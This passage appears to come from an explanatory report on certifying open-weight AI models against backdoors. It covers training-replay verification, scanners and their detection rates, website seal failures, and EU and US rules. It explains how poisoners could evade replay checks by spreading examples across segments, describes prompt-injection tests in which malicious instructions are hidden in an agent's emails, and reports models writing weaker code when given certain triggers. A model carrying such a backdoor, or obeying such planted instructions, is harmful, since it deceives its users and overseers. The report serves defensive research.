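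error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ is the publisher's next checkpoint, and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights, so an error of 0.05 means the two results differ by 5 per cent of the average distance the weights moved. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the error is rarely zero even for an honest publisher, and the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

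Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper test to use on every segment. Models do slightly better on examples they have just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. For an example d, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on d

at several checkpoints. In experiments with two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, the average was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the examples. If a publisher claims to have used data that it actually skipped, this peak should be missing. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of training.

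These methods are better at catching large lies about the data than small ones. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and Lelle needed only 25 examples to poison an adapter. The memorisation test also checks for data that the publisher claimed but didn't use, whereas a poisoner wants to hide data that it did use. Repeating the right segment of training might expose the extra data, if its effect on the weights exceeded the tolerance.

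The method does deal with another way of cheating, in which the publisher chooses a seed that suits it. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Choi and colleagues have the publisher commit in advance to the seed and the order of the data. Taking away the choice of seed also makes it harder to plant the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in a model's random numbers.

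The starting weights need checking too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could train a model on private data first and present the result as the first checkpoint. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have the original publisher's records, so it could prove only what it had added to the model.

Publishers may also refuse to hand over valuable data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a technical alternative, running the checks on a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier sees the results but not the data.

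Cryptography could in theory remove the need to trust anyone with the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers are beginning to build prototypes, but that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it produced a certain answer. In one system, ZkAudit, the publisher commits to a dataset and model weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the dataset, such as how often a suspicious phrase occurs, without seeing the rest of the data. To find poisoned examples this way, the auditor would need some idea of what to look for.

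Even a perfect proof of which data a model was trained on wouldn't show that the data is clean, so an honest publisher could still release a poisoned model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to let a verifier confirm which data went into a model, but notes that this guarantees only that the publisher used the data it provided. Someone still has to check that data for poison, and for a large language model it may include much of the public web.

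### An example certificate

None of these proposals includes a complete certificate for an open-weight model. The table shows what a certificate for a Norwood release might contain. The company, model, version numbers and inspection are invented, but the detectors' test results are real.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Norwood-8B, version 2.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Exact files | SHA-256 hash of the manifest that lists every file, printed in full |
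| Training records examined | Training code, random seed, hashed list of the data, and 20 of 1,000 training segments, which the certifier chose at random and repeated |
| First detector | Microsoft's language model scanner, version 1.3. Result: not flagged. In tests, it detected 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models |
| Second detector | Activation-matched fine-tuning, version 0.9, using an older Norwood model as the anchor. Result: two examiners read the 26 top-ranked groups of prompts and found nothing suspicious. False positive rate unknown |
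| Derivatives covered | One 4-bit copy, identified by its own hash, which the certifier reproduced from the original weights and scanned separately |
| Derivatives not covered | All other compressed copies, all fine-tuned versions and all adapters |
| Expiry date | 12 months after issue |
| Grounds for revocation | Someone finds a backdoor, the training records turn out to be false, an attacker steals Norwood's signing key, or new tests show that a detector misses many more backdoors than the certificate states |

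The certificate is much weaker evidence than its length suggests. If an attacker put all the poisoned examples in one training segment, the certifier would have only a 2 per cent chance of rerunning that segment. If the attacker spread 25 examples over 25 segments, the certifier would have about a 40 per cent chance of rerunning at least one of those segments, but a single example might change the weights too little to exceed the tolerance.

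The scan results are some evidence that a model is clean, but weaker evidence than a buyer might assume. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models like this one is poisoned, and Microsoft's scanner catches 88 per cent of the poisoned ones and hardly ever flags a clean one. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being poisoned. But the 88 per cent comes from tests on one kind of backdoor, and the scanner may catch far fewer of the backdoors real attackers use.

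The version numbers and expiry date matter because attackers can adapt to a detector once they know how it works. Without the version number, a user can't tell whether the certifier ran the detector before or after an important fix. A model that passed every test in one year might also fail a better test in the next, even though its weights haven't changed.

Revoking a model's certificate wouldn't remove the model from anyone's computer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When users found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people using and sharing existing copies. Revocation would protect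 only users whose software regularly checked whether the certificate was still valid.

### What happened with website seals

In the late 1990s, companies began selling seals of approval to websites that promised to respect their visitors' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the sites with seals were safer. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up for their mailing lists and installed their downloads, then recorded which sites sent junk mail or spyware.

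A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The best-known seal, TRUSTe, failed this test:

| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a certificate that is easy to get is worth most to those who have the most to hide. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

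TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on users' complaints. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor's later tests found that none of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of those on TRUSTe's January 2006 list. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that the sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.

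A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined its applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (1.0 per cent) were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimated difference was reversed. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, with a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants.

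TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful site had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that the sites it approved were safer than others. A fairer defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that ordinary users don't make this distinction and read a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman discloses having been on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

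The incentives would be much the same for models. A criminal distributing a poisoned model would value a certificate more than a student sharing a research project would, so a certificate that relied on publishers' own statements might attract dishonest publishers. The size of the effect is less informative about models, because nobody knows how many model publishers are dishonest.

Models would also be harder to check than websites. Edelman could expose TRUSTe's mistakes because SiteAdvisor independently identified untrustworthy sites. There is no equally reliable way to find poisoned models, so a careless certifier could go unnoticed for much longer.

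### Do higher security scores mean safer software?

The OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that scores open-source projects from 0 to 10 on their security practices, such as whether a second person reviews changes to the code. It measures the kind of practices a certifier of vendors would look at, but the score is not a certificate.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) was an early study that compared scores with reported vulnerabilities, using 2,422 JavaScript or Python packages. Each extra point on the overall score was associated with about half a vulnerability more, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The score explained only 4 per cent of the variation, and every package in the sample already had at least one reported vulnerability. Popularity may account for the result, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads,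 and people find more flaws in software that many people use and test.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a larger study, found the expected link between higher scores and fewer vulnerabilities. It examined 146,951 JavaScript packages and included flaws in each package's dependencies, which the earlier study had missed. After matching projects of similar age, size and popularity, it estimated that those with above-average scores had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 16.4 across all projects.

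Part of that difference may be built into the score, because Scorecard also checks whether a project has known vulnerabilities that it hasn't fixed. In the matched comparison, however, projects that did more code review had more open vulnerabilities, and projects with higher overall scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable components. The study couldn't show whether signing releases helps, because Scorecard had no conclusive evidence about signing for 97.7 per cent of the projects.

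These studies modestly support the idea that careful organisations produce software with fewer accidental flaws. That matters for the threat from outsiders who break in through such flaws, and perhaps from employees who would have to get a change past a reviewer. It has little bearing on deliberate backdoors, because the studies count flaws that somebody found and published, and a vendor planning to poison its own model could score 10 on every practice.

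### Who would pay?

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it turned away, so strict standards would have cost it money. A model certifier paid the same way would have the same reason to be lenient. Edelman suggests making certifiers legally liable for negligence and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability might work for a certifier that skipped a test it claimed to have run, but it would be harder to apply to one that ran every test and missed a backdoor that no available detector could find. Alternatively, a model hub could collect the fees and choose the certifier, so that publishers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

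Volunteers could struggle to get certified even if it were free. A small team would have to save its checkpoints so that a verifier could repeat segments of its training. The weights alone for 1,000 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 16 terabytes. Many volunteers also fine-tune models on data they have no right to share. If users came to expect certificates, they might abandon good models from people who couldn't get certified and use models from a few large companies instead.

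Zahan and Williams found signs of a similar burden in ordinary software. Large, new projects with higher scores replaced vulnerable components faster, but small, old ones with higher scores did so more slowly. Zahan and Williams think the extra work that security practices create may explain the delay. It isn't clear how far funding would solve this. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) compared the funding of popular open-source packages with their Scorecard results, but called its statistical evidence only moderately strong.

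Certifying only the most important models would reduce the burden. Enyedi intends certified modules for critical uses and would leave the existing open collections as they are. For models, a hub or government could pay to certify the few dozen base models that most others come from, and the volunteers who adapt them would pay nothing. Certifiers can also save work by reusing information that publishers already provide. For this reason, Barclay and colleagues' prototype copied part of its bill of materials from the model's existing documentation.

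### Certificates and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a certificate tied to a hash of the original weights doesn't cover the fine-tuned version. Casper and colleagues note that different people often modify an open-weight model in many stages, and any of them could add a backdoor. Certifying every version would be impractical, since Hugging Face alone has more than 3 million public models.

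A certificate for the base model would still be useful to people who fine-tune it on their own data, because they would know both that the original passed certain tests and what they have added since. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned version would know less, but could compare it with the certified original. Several of the best detection methods depend on a clean reference model, so supplying one may be the most practical benefit of certification.

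Certification would also make mistakes more harmful. If a certifier approved a poisoned base model, people would use it as the clean reference, and comparing its descendants with it would not reveal the backdoor they inherited.

### False assurance

People can easily trust a reassuring symbol without checking the evidence behind it. In Barclay and colleagues' prototype, a green tick appears next to information that the publisher signed and nobody has altered or revoked, even if the publisher lied. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, but probably few people read the terms, and one customer said the seal had brought in more registrations.

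A certifier could reduce the problem by reporting the detectors' error rates and the list of uncovered copies alongside each result, instead of issuing a simple pass. Software could then enforce limits that people overlook, for example by rejecting a fine-tuned model submitted under its base model's certificate. But an honest certifier would have to state that current scans of language models could miss several kinds of backdoor, and publishers may not want to pay for a certificate that says so.

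### Trust by country of origin

Without good evidence about a model, people may judge it by the country it comes from, which is partly reasonable. A government may be able to force a company to plant a backdoor or mislead an auditor, and foreign certifiers may be unable to demand the company's records. These concerns apply to dishonest vendors, the case in which certification is weakest.

A model's country of origin doesn't show whether its weights are poisoned. Outside attackers or dishonest employees can poison a model at a company in any country. Many models also have no single country of origin because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the stages of modification often take place in different jurisdictions. For example, a Canadian company might fine-tune a Chinese model, and a volunteer in Brazil might make the compressed copy that most people download.

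How much weight a certifier should give a model's country of origin depends on how good the other evidence is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 models from country A is poisoned and 1 in 1,000 from country B. If a model from A passes a scanner as accurate as HTell was on image classifiers, its chance of being poisoned falls to about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the chance for an unscanned model from B. If the scanner detects only 88 per cent of poisoned models, as Microsoft's did in its tests on language models, the chance falls to about 1 in 800, slightly higher than for the unscanned model from B. A certifier could reasonably use the country of origin to decide which models to examine first, as long as it then applied the same tests to all of them.

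## Which laws and model hubs already require checks?

No EU or US law yet requires anyone to scan a public model's weights for backdoors, and no major hub appears to do so routinely. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since from December 2027 it will require suppliers of certain high-risk systems to guard against poisoned pretrained components. Most other rules cover what a model can do, such as write hacking software, or how well its developer keeps intruders out.

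| Rule or practice | Who checks | Does the check look for poisoned weights? | Are open releases covered? | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's supplier | Where appropriate, with no set test | Yes, once they are part of a high-risk system | Correction or withdrawal, and fines |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | Not specifically | Yes | Fines and limits on sale |
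| EU Cyber Resilience Act, voluntary attestation | Developers, users or third parties | Not specified | Yes, but perhaps not weights | No penalty for staying out |
| US pre-release framework | The government, if the developer agrees | No, it tests hacking ability | Unclear | No power to block a release |
| US defence contracts | The contractor | The law covers poisoned data and tampering, with no set test | Only if a contractor uses them | Depends on contract rules still to come |
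| Hugging Face | The hub and outside scanning companies | No | Yes | Usually a warning |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, for prominent models | Not with its backdoor scanner, as far as is known | Some | Microsoft decides |

### The EU's rule on model poisoning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or forms part of a medical device. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change what they do. Where appropriate, that includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training", which the article calls model poisoning. The BadNets experiment demonstrated this kind of attack by building a Swedish traffic-sign classifier on a poisoned US one.

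The duty falls on the company that puts the finished system on the market, even if someone else published the pretrained model. Most of these companies will assess their own compliance. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires an outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Article 15 doesn't set a detection rate or specify a method. A supplier could run several scanners, or argue that checking a well-known publisher's signature was enough in the circumstances. Technical standards will probably settle some of this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines how hard the rules may be to apply in light of machine-learning research, and is intended to help the people writing those standards. Poisoned weights are an especially difficult case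 because no scan can prove that a language model is clean.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

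Article 2 generally exempts open-source AI systems from these rules unless they are high-risk, so an open-source model loses this protection when it becomes part of a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows a further exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act normally requires a supplier of components to agree in writing to give the company using them the information it needs. It exempts people who publish components under open-source licences, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a company builds a volunteer's small open-source text classifier into a hiring tool, the company has to deal with the risk of poisoning but may get no help from the volunteer.

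If a high-risk system breaks the rules, national authorities can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A supplier that took sensible precautions but missed a well-hidden backdoor would have a reasonable defence, since the article requires only measures appropriate to the risk.

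General-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. Open-source publishers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The Act's explanation of the cybersecurity duty lists leaks, theft and unauthorised access but not backdoors, though a developer could test for them.

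Few of the models that people download to adapt are anywhere near that size. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. A poisoned model of this size could have thousands of descendants without ever coming under Article 55.

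### Voluntary attestation for open-source software

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on hardware and software security, comes much closer to certification. Article 25 lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's security requirements. The programmes are meant to help manufacturers meet their duty to take care that outside components, including open-source ones, don't make their products insecure.

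No such programme appears to be running yet. The Commission is allowed to create one but doesn't have to, and manufacturers' main duties under the Act don't begin until 11 December 2027.

An attestation might not cover a pretrained model's weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers. It also counts software as open-source only if the source code is openly shared and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models come with restrictive licences or without their training code. A programme could therefore assess only the script that loads a model, which would help against malicious code but not against poisoning.

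### The US pre-release framework

US federal policy on testing new models is voluntary and focuses on hacking. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, informed by classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, so developers that decline to take part face no penalty under them.

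Officials went through the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed-source models and would not restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy.

The exemption looked temporary almost immediately. The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting had said they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described a *Wired* story that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they matched the best closed models.

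It is not publicly known whether that change took effect. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Including open models in the framework would do little to protect against backdoors, because its tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and a poisoned model can score high or low on them. The framework also depends on the developer's cooperation, which limits its use for Chinese releases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

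From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits. These could give an outsider a regular view of a developer's practices, which is one thing a certifier would want. But auditors will find a poisoned model only if they test for one, and the requirement doesn't cover the small publishers that release most of the models on a hub.

### Government tests of foreign open-weight models

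The US government doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights like anyone else. It has tested such models several times, but no published evaluation appears to include a search for backdoors.

A centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it published the evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new name and lists its tasks, which include assessing the security risks of using adversaries' systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".

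CAISI, for example, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It measured the model's general ability, its hacking skill, how easily outsiders could hijack it and how often it refused dangerous requests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release.

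The hijacking test is the closest to a backdoor test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. For each task, CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. But the test covers instructions that any outsider could write. A model with a planted backdoor could pass every time, because a public list of attacks is unlikely to contain the trigger.

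The same applies to the refusal tests. In one, CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, then tried 30 public jailbreaks on them. A backdoor that switched off refusals would have shown up only if one of those prompts happened to contain the trigger.

CAISI's results also apply to one particular version of the model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at two levels of precision, and CAISI tested the compressed version because Z.ai seemed to use it to serve customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that compression hadn't noticeably harmed the model. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it wouldn't settle whether the model has a backdoor, since someone can build a model that behaves differently after compression.

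The centre's other evaluations are similar. NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and raised concerns about censorship. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, also a Chinese model, in November 2025. It later assessed Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The government may have run backdoor tests that it hasn't published, especially since the centre works with the intelligence agencies, but a company deciding whether to adapt one of these models couldn't use those results.

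Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested five models, four of them Chinese, for security flaws in the code they wrote. It used 27 trigger conditions that varied the language of the request and who the user appeared to be. Three of the four Chinese models repeatedly wrote vulnerable code, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. The flaws passed an ordinary code review and showed up only in security testing.

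This is the right kind of experiment because it tests whether a harmless-looking detail in the prompt makes the output more dangerous. However, the evidence is more limited than the size of the study suggests. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models often refused. If the scored tests were spread evenly, each model had about 200, or seven or eight for each trigger condition.

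Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that someone had planted it. A model trained to be wary of certain political subjects might write worse code whenever they came up, without anyone intending that. Booz Allen sells security services to the US government, so a replication by a group with less at stake would be valuable. And 27 conditions are very few compared with the number of possible triggers.

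### Rules for defence contractors

A binding requirement is most likely to appear first in US defence procurement. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must cover dishonest insiders, poisoned data in the supply chain and deliberate tampering, and it applies to model weights and training data as well as code. The department must then change its purchasing rules to make contractors follow it.

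A volunteer who publishes a model has no contract with the department, so they have no duty under this law. But if a contractor builds the volunteer's model into a system that the department acquires, the contractor must protect the model's weights too. Like the EU, Congress has made the company that uses the model responsible.

The law also requires the department to build, where feasible, on its existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which some contractors must have an independent security assessment before they can win certain contracts. If the department extends this scheme to AI, it could become the first compulsory certification of AI vendors that takes poisoning into account. It would certify a company's practices, so it would help most against intruders and rogue employees.

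It is too early to say how demanding the rules will be. Congress required a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It also told the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, set a 180-day deadline for an internal policy on threats including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. Neither provision prescribes a test for backdoors in model weights.

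### What model hubs and catalogues look for

Hugging Face scans uploaded files in open releases of every size for malware and for passwords that publishers left in by mistake. It also lists the commands in pickle files, an older format for storing models that can run commands as soon as a program loads it. Scanners from security companies such as Protect AI and JFrog examine the files as well. If a scanner finds a problem, the site usually shows a warning next to the file, but users can still download it.

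These checks target code. Hugging Face also encourages publishers to use safetensors, a format that holds only numbers, so loading a file can't run commands. This blocks a common attack on users but doesn't protect against poisoned weights.

A scanner described as detecting backdoors may not detect poisoned models. In a 2025 post, *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft listed "backdoor detection" among the checks it runs on the most prominent models in its Foundry catalogue before release. It described this as looking for signs such as the ability to run arbitrary code or make network calls, which a model poisoned to misread a stop sign would not show. Another listed check examines a model's layers and weights for tampering or corruption. This could in principle reveal some poisoning, but Microsoft gave no detection rates for it.

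In its 2026 post about the scanner for poisoned language models, the only scanning Microsoft mentions as a service in Foundry is malware scanning for high-visibility models. It describes the backdoor scanner as research that lays the groundwork for scanning at scale, and invites people with suspicious models to get in touch. It doesn't say that models must pass the backdoor scanner to enter the catalogue. A user who picks a model from Foundry can reasonably expect some protection from malicious code, but shouldn't assume that anyone has searched the weights for a trigger.

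Many organisations add a check of their own between the hub and their systems. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, observes that developers often experiment with models straight from Hugging Face, while production use tends to move towards scanned files, curated catalogues or an internal hub. Brandes proposes a rule for deciding when an organisation can defend admitting an outside file directly. It scores four things from 0 to 3, and the file passes if

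min(identity, route, revocation) ≥ authority

Authority is how much damage the file could do where it will run. Identity is how precisely the organisation knows which file it has. Route is how well the organisation controls the way files come in. Revocation is how quickly it can withdraw a file.

Suppose a bank wants to use a model from Norwood, the fictional company in the signing example, to approve loans. The authority score is 3 because the model affects a regulated decision. If the bank's software downloads whatever is currently under Norwood's name on a public hub, the identity score is 1 and the route score is 0, so the model fails. If the bank specifies an exact version, verifies the signature, admits models only through an approved internal catalogue and can withdraw them quickly, all three scores can reach 3 and the model passes.

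The rule is a proposal, which Brandes supports with cases rather than a survey of what organisations do. It deliberately leaves out how a model behaves, which Brandes says the organisation should settle separately afterwards. If Norwood had poisoned the model before signing it, the bank could get full marks on every part of the test and still approve loans for anyone who knew the trigger.
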